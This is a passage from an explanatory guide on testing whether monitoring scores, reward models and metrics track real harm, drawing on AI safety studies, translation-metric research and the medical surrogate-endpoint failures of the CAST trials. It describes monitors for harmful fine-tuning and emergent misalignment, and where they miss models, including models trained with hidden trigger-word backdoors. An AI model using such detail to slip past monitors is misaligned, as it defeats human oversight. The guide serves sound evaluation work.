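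One reward model, from the RLHFlow project, looked stable under every edit, but its correlation with correctness was only 0.100 before any edits, so there was little correlation for them to remove. An evaluator who reports stability should therefore also report how well the score responds to real harm.

The reordering results call for some caution. Annotators checked 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reorderings had broken the answer or the reasoning. At that rate, about 565 of 5,000 reorderings would be invalid, but the researchers removed only 313 solutions for all reasons combined. Some broken solutions probably remained, and lower reward model scores for those solutions would be correct.

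### Graded doses

Comparing a harmless version with a very harmful one shows whether a score changes at all. Testing several levels of harm in between also shows whether the score keeps changing as the harm increases, and how small a difference it can detect.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, varied the harm in unusually small steps. They gave four open models a short round of extra training on 100 examples, and set the share of examples in which the answer complied with a harmful request at 19 levels between 0% and 100%. Ten runs at each level produced 190 checkpoints per model. Their score uses only the model's weights, comparing how training changed them with the changes produced by purely harmful and purely harmless training. The rank correlation between this score and the harmful share was between 0.986 and 0.992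 in the four models.

Training data with more harmful answers also contained more harmful requests, so the score might have been tracking the requests rather than the answers. Bao and colleagues therefore trained matched pairs of models on identical requests, giving one model compliant answers and the other refusals. As the share of harmful requests increased, the score rose in the models trained on compliant answers, but stayed much lower and generally fell in those trained on refusals.

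However, a share of training data is a setting, not a harm. Bao and colleagues also measured how often four kinds of attack got a harmful answer from the model, using a set of 300 checkpoints. The score's rank correlation with this attack success rate was between 0.716 and 0.931. The results for training data share and attack success come from different sets of checkpoints, so they can be compared only roughly. But the attack success result is closer to what a user of the score wants to know, and an evaluator who reported only the training data result would probably overstate how well the score tracks behaviour.

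The series also covered only one kind of harm. When Bao and colleagues trained models to produce toxic text only after a secret trigger word, the original score had an AUROC of 0.232, so it usually ranked the altered models below the clean ones. Adding examples of this kind of training to the comparison set raised the AUROC to 0.721.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, let the harm grow during training. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Their alarm measures how far a model's internal activity has moved in seven directions, which correspond to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. It uses these movements to predict the share of misaligned answers and sounds when the prediction exceeds 6%. The researchers checked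 the alarm against GPT-4o's grading of the model's actual answers. A second AI judge gave each of the 36 test runs the same safe or dangerous label as GPT-4o did.

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the alarm on four datasets and tested it on three others. With the best of three prediction methods, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and gave 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones (2.0%). With the simplest, a linear method, it missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 21.1% of safe ones.

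The 468 test checkpoints came from 36 training runs with 13 checkpoints each, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so the tests were not independent. The researchers therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole runs, which gave a 95% interval of 0.4% to 3.6% for the share of dangerous checkpoints missed.

The experiments also included a matched control with advice on extreme sports. Two copies of each model learned from the same questions, one with dangerous answers and one with safe answers. In one model, the safe training moved the internal activity 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. An alarm based only on the amount of movement would have flagged ordinary training as harmful much more often than one based on predicted misalignment.

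The alarm was less reliable outside the conditions used for calibration. One of the four models used for calibration was a Qwen 2.5 model. On a larger version of that model, the alarm missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers refitted it, and it still missed 16.4% afterwards. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and refitting did not make it reliable. The alarm gave little warning. In 16 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it sounded at the same checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the 6% line, and in four runs it sounded later. Its practical use is to show when an expensive behavioural test is worth running.

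The clearest rules for accepting or rejecting a score come from a study of music games. Lin (2026), in *ChartGenEval*, tested automatic scores for computer-generated charts, the sequences of notes that players hit in time with a song. Lin designed the scores and the ways of damaging charts on 40 songs, then fixed the analysis before looking at results for 80 new songs. Each kind of damage had three strengths, such as moving notes by 10, 20 or 30 milliseconds, with five random repeats of each. After orienting every score so that higher meant better, Lin accepted a response only if it met all of these conditions:

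- The score fell as the damage increased, measured by a rank correlation within each chart and averaged over songs.
- The strongest damage lowered the score compared with a matched control.
- Edits that should not matter, such as moving the notes and the song's clock together by one second, left the score unchanged.
- At least 72 of the 80 songs gave usable results.

The first two conditions required the whole 99.5% interval to lie below zero. Lin used 99.5% instead of the usual 95% to allow for ten planned comparisons. An interval at or above zero would have contradicted the claim, and anything else would have been inconclusive. All nine distinct tests passed, but the strength of the response varied widely. The average rank correlation was −0.940 for sudden bursts of extra notes and −0.234 for rare timing errors.

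On the first 40 songs, two familiar measures moved in the wrong direction. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a sequence is to a language model, and lower values are usually read as better. It fell by 37% when Lin replaced varied patterns with common ones. A measure of self-similarity rose by 62% when charts collapsed into a repeating loop, so maximising it as a sign of quality would have rewarded the fault.

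### A sample plan

Suppose a company wants to know whether a monitoring score rises when its coding assistant starts writing programs with security holes. The following plan combines the designs above. Its numbers are a reasonable starting point, though a company with expensive models may have to use fewer runs.

1. Fix the direction and the rule. Before training anything, write down that a higher score should mean more security holes, and which result would count as failure. Decide how to treat missing results too. Gemini 3 Flash gave unreadable output on 153 of Weng and colleagues' rewritten prompts, and counting those as changed verdicts raised its excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

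2. Choose five doses. Train copies of the assistant on data in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the example programs are insecure. A score unrelated to the dose has a 1 in 120 chance of putting five levels in exactly the right order, compared with 1 in 24 for four levels and 1 in 6 for three. Most of the doses are low because a monitor is most useful before the harm is large.

3. Repeat each dose five times, with a new random seed and a new sample of examples. Each training run counts as one observation, however many programs the resulting model writes.

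4. Add a matched control. For every run with insecure examples, train another copy on the same requests but with secure programs as the answers. This adds 20 runs to the original 25. If the score rises just as much in the controls, it is responding to the requests or to training in general.

5. Measure the harm at every dose. Run automated attacks on the programs that each copy writes, and use the share that the attacks break as the reference outcome. If a dose of 5% leaves this share unchanged, a good score should hardly move there either.

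6. Make harmless edits. Rename variables and change the comments and layout, check that the programs still behave identically, and score them again. Compare the change with the variation from scoring the same program twice, and with the rise at the smallest dose that measurably increased the harm. If renaming variables moves the score as much as that dose does, the score can't reliably detect harm at that level.

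7. Confirm the result on a model that played no part in designing the score, and on a second kind of fault, such as a security hole that appears only when the request contains a trigger word.

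## Computing a rank correlation and its uncertainty

Once an evaluator has measured the score and the harm in every condition, they check how similarly the two rank the conditions, usually with Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. Like the AUROC, these rank correlations depend only on order, so stretching the scale of either measurement doesn't change them.

### Rho, tau and AUROC

For Spearman's rho, rank the n conditions from 1 to n by harm and again by score. Let d be the difference between a condition's two ranks. If there are no ties,

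rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Rho is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the score is unrelated to the harm, rho is 0 on average.

Kendall's tau compares conditions two at a time. A pair is concordant if the more harmful condition has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower score. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

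Tau's divisor is the total number of pairs. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means that the score orders 80% of pairs correctly. Machine translation researchers call this share pairwise accuracy. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that it is tau on another scale.

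Because rho squares the differences in rank, one badly misplaced condition can lower it more than several small swaps do. For six conditions in order of rising harm, a score that swaps each neighbouring pair, giving ranks 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, has a rho of 0.83 and a tau of 0.60. A score that orders five conditions correctly but gives the mildest the highest rank has a rho of 0.14 and a tau of 0.33. A report should name the measure it uses, because a rho of 0.6 and a tau of 0.6 are not equally good results.

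For a yes-or-no outcome, compare every harmful case with every harmless one. With h harmful cases, s harmless ones and T pairs with equal scores,

AUROC = (C + T/2) / (h × s)

Suppose three harmful answers have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones have 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the 12 pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer, 10 are concordant, 1 is discordant and 1 is tied. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 10.5/12, or 0.875.

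Doubling the AUROC and subtracting 1 gives (C − D) / (h × s), a rank measure known as Somers' D, which is 0.75 in this example. Like tau, it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a useless score, and a negative value corresponds to an AUROC below 0.5. Tau doesn't suit a yes-or-no outcome because it also counts pairs in which both cases are harmful or both are harmless, and these have no right order. They make up 9 of the 21 pairs here, so even a perfect score would have a tau of 12/21, or 0.57.

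### Six conditions and two monitors

Suppose a company trains six copies of a coding assistant, each on a larger share of insecure examples than the last. It measures the share of each copy's programs that automated attacks can break, and tries out two monitors.

| Copy | Programs broken | Monitor A: score (rank) | Monitor B: score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.11 (1) | 0.11 (1) |
| 2 | 5% | 0.15 (2) | 0.22 (3) |
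| 3 | 9% | 0.22 (3) | 0.38 (5) |
| 4 | 14% | 0.38 (5) | 0.52 (6) |
| 5 | 22% | 0.31 (4) | 0.31 (4) |
| 6 | 35% | 0.52 (6) | 0.15 (2) |

Monitor A ranks every copy correctly except for swapping copies 4 and 5. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/210, or 0.943. Of the 15 pairs, 14 are concordant and 1 is discordant, so tau is 13/15, or 0.867. Six scores can fall in 720 orders. Only the perfect order and the five that swap one neighbouring pair have a rho of at least 0.943, so an unrelated score would reach that value with a probability of 6/720, or 0.8%.

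For monitor B, the squared differences add up to 26 and rho is 0.257. Nine pairs are concordant and six are discordant, so tau is 0.2. Of the 720 possible orders, 237 (33%) give a rho at least as high. Someone who saw only these numbers would probably conclude that monitor B responds weakly or not at all.

A plot shows that monitor B orders the first four copies correctly and the last three in reverse. It might work well as an early warning on mildly damaged models, but it gives the most dangerous copy a lower score than copy 2. The correlation can't reveal this pattern, because a score with the jumbled ranks 3, 5, 1, 2, 6, 4 has the same rho and tau. Every rank correlation should therefore come with a plot of the score against the harm.

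The peak in the plot could also be due to chance. About 4% of random orderings of six values rise to a single peak and then fall, and people easily find patterns in data they have already seen. Before relying on the peak, the company should train more copies around and above the level of copy 4 and check whether the score falls again.

### Ties

Coarse scores often produce ties, as do severity scales with few levels. For rho, the usual method gives tied conditions the average of the ranks they would have filled, then calculates Pearson's correlation, defined below, on the ranks. The shortcut with d² is no longer exact. For tau, the usual correction is tau-b:

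tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T_h)(N − T_s))

N is the total number of pairs, T_h the number tied on harm and T_s the number tied on the score. Another measure, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, leaves out tied pairs and divides C − D by C + D.

This choice can change the result a lot. If a monitor gives five of the six copies a score of 0 and the worst copy 0.3, five pairs are concordant, none is discordant and ten are tied. Gamma is 1, even though the monitor doesn't distinguish between five of the copies. Rho is 0.65, tau-b is 0.58, and the uncorrected tau is 0.33. Gamma especially overstates the performance of scores that rarely change, so it is a poor choice for a monitor.

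### Ranks or Pearson's correlation

Pearson's correlation, r, uses the measured values x and y instead of their ranks:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. If harm has six equally spaced levels and the score doubles from each level to the next, rho is 1 but r is 0.91. Ranks are also safer when only the order of the harm levels is meaningful, as with "mild", "serious" and "severe", or when one condition is far from the rest.

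A single extreme condition can produce almost any r. For example, if four conditions have harms of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and scores of 2, 4, 1 and 3, both r and rho are 0. Adding a fifth condition with a harm of 100 and a score of 100 raises r to 0.999 but rho only to 0.5, because ranking limits an outlier's influence without removing it.

Machine translation researchers found this problem in their own results. They use automatic metrics in place of human ratings, and a yearly conference, WMT, tests those metrics against human ratings across many translation systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the 2019 results, which used Pearson's correlation. One metric, YiSi-2, had an r of 0.92 across 22 English–German systems, but −0.01 when two outlying systems were removed. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 had given one bad system a very high score, and removing that system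 changed r from −0.77 to 0.13.

To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues take each system's distance from the median human rating and divide it by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They exclude systems with a result above 2.5. One extreme system barely changes the median, unlike the average and standard deviation. They apply the rule only to the human ratings, because a large difference between a system's metric score and its human rating is evidence about the metric.

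Excluding an outlier can also raise the correlation. Most metrics overrated one bad Gujarati–English system, and removing it raised the r of BLEU, a word-overlap metric, from 0.83 to 0.97. In a safety test, the outlier may be the only dangerous model. Reporting the correlation both with and without the outlier is better than choosing one.

Rank correlation can penalise a metric as much for swapping two nearly identical systems as for swapping two very different ones. According to Thompson and colleagues, WMT used Spearman's rho until 2013, then switched to Pearson's r for this reason. In 2021 it adopted pairwise accuracy, partly because of the outliers, and the problem with near-ties returned.

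Thompson and colleagues' answer is soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT adopted in 2024. For each pair of systems, they calculate one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric. Each is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and about 0.5 if the data cannot separate the two. The pair then earns

1 − |p_human − p_metric|

and the measure is the average over all pairs. If people see no difference between two systems (0.5) but the metric strongly prefers one (0.01), the metric earns 0.51. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give it 1 or 0, depending on which system happened to have the slightly higher human average. On one set of 14 systems, ordinary pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, while the soft version gave all 21 different ones. An AI evaluator with many conditions of similar harm could use the same method.

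The soft version is now common. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare whole translation systems, and *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) uses it as its main measure. The *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT, a spoken language translation conference, combines it with tau-b, which the track uses for single passages. The first of WMT's evaluation tasks is now to find each translation error and grade its severity, and the second is to predict quality scores (WMT, 2026).

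Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use the metric to reduce the number of human ratings needed rather than to replace them. To compare two systems, they average the difference in metric scores over many unrated texts, then correct that average using a smaller set that people have rated. If unrated texts are plentiful, this reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation between the differences in human ratings and in metric scores on the same texts. For example, a correlation of 0.6 reduces the number needed by about 36%.

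A correlation of −0.6 saves as many human ratings as one of +0.6, because squaring removes the sign. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against reading their measure as agreement. A score that tends to fall as harm rises can still help an evaluator estimate harm with fewer human ratings, provided those ratings are used to correct it, but it would be dangerous as an alarm.

### Permutation tests and clusters

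The calculation for monitor A, which compared its order with all 720 possible ones, was a permutation test. The general procedure is:

1. Calculate the correlation between score and harm.
2. Keep the harm values in place and shuffle the scores among the conditions.
3. Calculate the correlation again, and repeat for every possible order. If there are too many orders, use about 10,000 random shuffles.
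4. Find the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one. With random shuffles, count the real result as one of them, so that the p-value is never exactly 0.

The test needs no assumption about how the data are distributed. With six conditions, rho has to be at least 0.829 for a one-sided p-value below 5%. A one-sided test is appropriate if the evaluator fixed the score's orientation in advance. If the evaluator would also act on an inverted result, the test should count both extremes, which doubles monitor A's p-value to 12/720, or 1.7%. A low p-value is evidence only that the score and the harm are related, and with thousands of cases even a correlation of 0.05 can produce one.

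Shuffling assumes that every order would be equally likely if the score were unrelated to the harm. Cases that share a source break this assumption. Checkpoints from one training run are an example, because almost any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate. Answers to the same request or from the same model also form clusters.

The formula given earlier for panels of AI judges can be used to estimate roughly how much information is lost when checkpoints from the same training run are correlated. If the 13 checkpoints in each of Nghiem and colleagues' runs had a correlation of 0.5, all 468 would carry about as much information as 468 / (1 + 12 × 0.5), or 67, independent ones.

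Resampling whole clusters, as Nghiem and colleagues did, is a form of the bootstrap and gives a more honest interval:

1. Draw clusters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the cases in each drawn cluster and calculate the correlation or AUROC.
3. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

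With few clusters, this interval tends to be too narrow, and a permutation test that shuffles whole clusters is safer. Suppose a company tests 1,000 answers from each of four models and measures the harm once per model. The four harm values can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the test's p-value cannot be lower than 1/24, or 4.2%, however many answers the company collects.

To find out which of two scores is better, an evaluator should test the difference between their correlations rather than only check whether their intervals overlap. Both scores face the same conditions and the same errors in the reference outcome, so their correlations tend to rise and fall together. A permutation test can account for this. It puts both scores on a common scale, such as ranks, swaps them at random within each condition, and records how often the gap between the two correlations is at least as large as the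 observed one. Lavie and colleagues compare translation metrics with a test of this kind.

None of these methods corrects for sampling errors that the score and the reference outcome share, which can arise when both come from the same small sample of answers.

### How much a few conditions can show

Evaluators commonly approximate the 95% interval around a correlation r by first converting r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). With n conditions, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), so they add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert both ends back to correlations. For ten conditions with an observed correlation of 0, z ranges over ±1.96/√7, or ±0.74, which gives correlations from −0.63 to 0.63.

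| Conditions | 95% interval if the observed correlation is 0 | 95% interval if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.81 to 0.81 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 10 | −0.63 to 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | −0.44 to 0.44 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | −0.28 to 0.28 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

The formula is for Pearson's r on normally distributed data. For rho the true intervals are slightly wider, and with six conditions the figures are only a rough guide. Still, they show that a failed test on ten conditions proves little, since a correlation of 0 is compatible with both a fairly good score and one that tends to rank the conditions backwards. Showing that a score doesn't respond to harm takes many more conditions, or much larger differences in harm between them.

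### Narrow ranges and mixed groups

A simple formula shows how much a narrow range of harm lowers a correlation. Suppose the score equals the harm plus random error with a standard deviation of e, and the harm itself has a standard deviation of h across conditions. Then

r = h / √(h² + e²)

r is 0.95 when h is three times e, but 0.45 when h is half of e. The same monitor may therefore do well on models with 0% to 50% insecure training data but be unable to rank two ordinary releases.

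Correlations computed over only a few systems are unstable, which can make a metric look as if it fails on good translations. In WMT's 2019 test, the organisers found that in 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation between metrics and human ratings shrank as they narrowed the comparison to the best systems, and it approached zero or turned negative for the best four. Mathur and colleagues moved a window of fixed size along the whole range of quality and found that correlations were unstable everywhere when the window was small. For German–English, BLEU had a correlation of −1 with human ratings for the top four systems and a perfect correlation for the systems ranked second to fifth, although the two groups share three systems.

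Pooling groups with different averages can even reverse a correlation, as in the earlier example of models A and B. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and ranks don't prevent it. Suppose a company tests three models from each of two families:

| Model | Harm rank | Score rank |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, mildest | 1 | 4 |
| Family A, middle | 2 | 5 |
| Family A, worst | 3 | 6 |
| Family B, mildest | 4 | 1 |
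| Family B, middle | 5 | 2 |
| Family B, worst | 6 | 3 |

Within each family rho is 1, but across all six models it is −0.54. Conversely, if the score ranks were 3, 2, 1 for family A and 6, 5, 4 for family B, rho would be −1 within each family but 0.54 across all six models.

Calculating the correlation within each group, or counting only pairs from the same group, avoids this problem. The permutation test should then shuffle scores only within groups. Two families of three allow 36 arrangements, so perfect order in both has a p-value of 1/36, or 2.8%. But the company would still need the comparison across families to choose between them.

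When Lavie and colleagues judge metrics on single passages, they compare only translations of the same source text. They also include handicapped metrics as controls. One is computed from the source text alone, so a good result for it would show that a metric can do well on the test without judging translations. Someone evaluating a monitor could build a similar control by scoring only the user's request. If that score does nearly as well as the real monitor, which also uses the model's answer, the test mostly measures how well a score identifies risky requests.

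Groups can also differ in how their developers used the score. Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the translation systems that were unlikely to have been tuned to a metric. The average soft pairwise accuracy of COMET-22, which developers may well tune to, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that of BLEU stayed at about 0.77. BLEU had looked clearly better than COMET-22, but the two were level once the systems that might have been tuned were excluded.

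### What the order leaves out

A rank correlation can be perfect even when the scores miss a large jump in harm. If attacks succeed against six models 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 60% of the time, and the models' scores rise evenly from 0.10 to 0.15, rho is 1. Yet the last model scores only 0.01 higher than the one before it, although attacks succeed against it 12 times as often.

Lavie and colleagues fitted a non-decreasing curve relating the difference between two translation systems' scores to the probability that their human ratings also differ significantly. A gap of 0.87 BLEU points had an 80% chance of being statistically significant by BLEU's own scores, but the gap had to reach 3.0 points for an 80% chance of a significant difference in human ratings. With enough test cases, a difference in scores can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

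Rank measures also ignore calibration, meaning whether a score of 0.6 corresponds to a 60% chance of harm. Consider two groups of 100 cases, one with 10 harmful cases and the other with 60. One monitor gives the groups scores of 0.1 and 0.6, which match the actual rates of harm. Another gives them 0.01 and 0.02. Both monitors have an AUROC of 0.77, but the second monitor's scores imply 3 harmful cases in total, when there are 70.

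The Brier score does separate the two monitors. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none), so lower is better, and the monitors get 0.165 and 0.337. A monitor that gave every case 0.35 would have an AUROC of 0.5, but it would be perfectly calibrated on average, and its Brier score of 0.228 would be better than the second monitor's. Calibration and ranking therefore need separate checks. The simplest calibration check is to group cases by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that turned out harmful.

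Good ranking doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could pick out catastrophic translations, defined as those a person rated below 10 out of 100. They gave each metric the threshold that worked best on the test data and measured F1, which is high only if the metric catches most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. GPT-4.1 was the best metric at ranking whole translation systems when a human translation was available for comparison, but its F1 for translations from English into Bhojpuri was only 39%, compared with 78% for a second human rater. In practice nobody knows the best threshold in advance, so GPT-4.1 would probably do worse.

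An F1 value also needs a baseline. For Egyptian Arabic, many metrics reached about 76%, but the control that doesn't use the translation also reached 76%. Catastrophic translations were so common there that flagging nearly everything worked fairly well.

A rank correlation measures agreement across the whole range of scores, whereas optimisation selects from the top. If a developer generates ten answers to each request and keeps the one with the highest reward, users see mostly answers from the top tenth of the reward model's range. Suppose a reward model orders 90 of 100 answers correctly but places the other ten, whose true ranks are 46th to 55th from the bottom, above them all. Rho is still 0.85, even though none of the ten answers the model scores highest is among the ten best.

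In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the reward that shaped a language model's training by comparing the model's answers before and after that training. To test the method, they trained models on five known reward models and compared each reconstruction with the original. Besides Spearman's rho, they reported Agreement@Top-10%, the share of answers in one reward's top 10% that are also in the other's top 10%. For two unrelated rewards, this would be about 10%.

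Rho was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the overlap at the top was between 88.9% and 93.2%. Two scores that followed a joint normal distribution with a rho of 0.89 would share only about 70% of their top tenth, so these reconstructions agreed with the originals at the top more than expected from rho alone. Rho can therefore overstate or understate agreement at the top. Both measures compare one reward with another, so neither shows whether the top answers were good.

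The overlap ignores the order within the top tenth. In a sample of 100 answers, the top tenth contains only ten, so one more or one fewer shared answer changes the overlap by ten percentage points. An evaluator with a small budget for human ratings could spend much of it on the answers that the reward model rates highest and compare their average quality with that of a random sample. Correlating reward with quality inside the top tenth is less informative unless the sample is large, because the range there is narrow.

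## Judging a proxy from past trials and experiments

Past randomised trials can serve as conditions, just as models or checkpoints can. If researchers measured both a proxy and the real outcome in each trial, every trial gives one number for the treatment's effect on the proxy and another for its effect on the outcome. The proxy is useful for judging new treatments if, across trials, a treatment's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome.

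Medical researchers call such a proxy a surrogate endpoint and call the outcome it replaces the true endpoint. Tumour shrinkage, for example, can stand in for survival. Surrogates can shorten a trial by years, and American regulators approve some drugs early based on surrogate evidence. The leukaemia drug imatinib reached patients early because it improved their blood counts, and later studies confirmed that it prolonged survival (Hsiao and Parast, 2026, *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*).

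### The CAST heart-drug trials

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, and doctors hoped the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Researchers first checked whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats. It did in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989. Only these patients were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, so the comparison covered people in whom a drug was known to improve the proxy, extra heartbeats.

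According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the researchers stopped using both drugs. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, and the researchers could not explain why.

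The investigators continued testing moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II, but stopped it early because too many patients died in the first 14 days of treatment. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) also reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo over the long term, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

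### Association across people and across trials

Extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. The mistake was to infer that suppressing them would save lives. Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau (2025), in *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis*, distinguish two kinds of association. Individual-level association means people with a better surrogate tend to have a better outcome. Trial-level association means treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate tend to have a larger effect on the outcome. Someone choosing between treatments needs trial-level association, and one trial can't establish it, however many patients it has, because it provides only one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome.

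Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition: a surrogate must provide a valid test of whether the treatment has any effect on the true endpoint. In practice, researchers check two main conditions. The surrogate S must carry information about the true endpoint Y, and once they know S, knowing the treatment T must add nothing:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

If a drug prevents deaths only by lowering blood pressure, patients with the same blood pressure should have the same risk of death whether or not they took the drug.

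Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) object that these criteria are hard to verify and that they match Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary. A test of the equation may find an effect that the surrogate doesn't capture, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, especially in a small trial. Comparing patients with equal surrogate values also undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. Patients who reach a normal blood pressure with a drug may have started out sicker than those who reach it without one. Le Coent and colleagues raise this problem for early estimates of the proportion of a treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate.

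In 2000, Buyse and colleagues proposed a measure that uses many trials, the trial-level R². A simple version works as follows:

1. In each past trial, estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true endpoint.
2. Fit a line that predicts the effect on the endpoint from the effect on the surrogate, with each trial as one point.
3. Calculate R², the share of the variation in effects on the endpoint that the line explains.

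Researchers who use this approach accept a surrogate if the association is strong at both the individual level and the trial level. They also need to check the slope of the regression line, because R² doesn't show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets reviewed cases like CAST and described four ways in which a good correlate can fail as a surrogate:

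- The surrogate is a by-product of the disease and plays no part in causing the outcome.
- The disease causes harm in several ways, and the treatment blocks only the one that involves the surrogate.
- The treatment works in a way that bypasses the surrogate, so the surrogate misses a real effect.
- The treatment has other effects that are unrelated to the disease.

They accepted surrogates for deciding whether a treatment deserves a large trial, but wanted the large trial to measure the true endpoint except in rare cases. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming acknowledge in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that researchers resist this advice because trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive take substantial resources.

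### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate (a proxy for the true outcome), and improving the surrogate helps patients on average, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 2 units, and each unit removes 1 unit of harm. If the treatment also adds 3 units of harm through a separate path, total harm rises by 3 − 2 = 1 unit.

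Even a perfect trial-level correlation doesn't rule this out. Suppose three more treatments add the same 3 units of harm by the separate path but raise the proxy by 1, 4 and 5 units. They change the harm by +2, −1 and −2. Across the four trials, the effect on the proxy predicts the change in harm exactly, so R² is 1, but two of the four treatments increase the harm. Researchers can guard against this with the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit. Here, a treatment has to raise the proxy by more than 3 units. With real data the fitted line is uncertain, so the threshold would be higher.

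The paradox can also occur without a separate path. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, use an invented example of a heart drug and two kinds of patient:

| | 30% of patients | 70% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a normal rhythm without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Chance of a normal rhythm with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Chance of survival without a normal rhythm | 0% | 98% |
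| Chance of survival with a normal rhythm | 98% | 99% |

The drug makes a normal rhythm more likely in the larger group, where rhythm hardly affects survival, and less likely in the smaller group, where survival depends almost completely on rhythm. On average, the drug raises the chance of a normal rhythm by 62 percentage points and a normal rhythm raises the chance of survival by 30 points, yet the drug lowers the chance of survival by 5 points.

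Yin and colleagues derive a condition that rules out the paradox when both measures are binary and the treatment acts only through the surrogate. The surrogate's average effect on the outcome must exceed a threshold, which researchers can calculate from the surrogate results in the new trial and the outcomes of untreated patients in an earlier study. In the heart drug example, the threshold is about 37 points and the actual effect is 30, so the condition correctly does not rule out the paradox.

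A treatment that improves the average outcome may still harm many people. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, construct a case that satisfies Prentice's criterion. In this case, the treatment makes nobody's surrogate worse, and a better surrogate harms nobody. The treatment improves the average outcome by 3 percentage points but harms 23.5% of people.

### Predicting the paradox in a new trial

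Two methods from 2026 apply when researchers have measured only the surrogate in a new trial. Hsiao and Parast estimate the probability that the treatment does harm. They use past trials to fit curves relating the surrogate to the outcome, one for treated patients and one for controls. They then simulate the new trial hundreds of times, letting its curves differ from the average as much as those of past trials did. The estimate is the share of simulations in which the treatment makes the outcome worse.

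In six simulated settings with ten past trials and 100 patients per group, the average estimate from flexible curves was within 0.03 of the true probability. When Hsiao and Parast instead assumed straight lines in a setting where the true relationship was curved, the average estimate was 0.838 and the true probability was 0.078.

They also tried the method on a comparison of two schizophrenia drugs, using a short symptom scale as the surrogate for a longer one and treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate trial. For a psychiatrist whose patients showed the paradox, the estimated probability was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.345. For one whose patients did not, it was 0.02, with a standard error of 0.308. The first estimate is higher, as it should be, but with errors that large the difference could easily be due to chance, and a probability of 0.15 might not have stopped anyone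 from using the surrogate. The method also assumes that a new trial will differ from past trials only as much as they differed from each other, so it can't account for a drug with a new kind of side effect.

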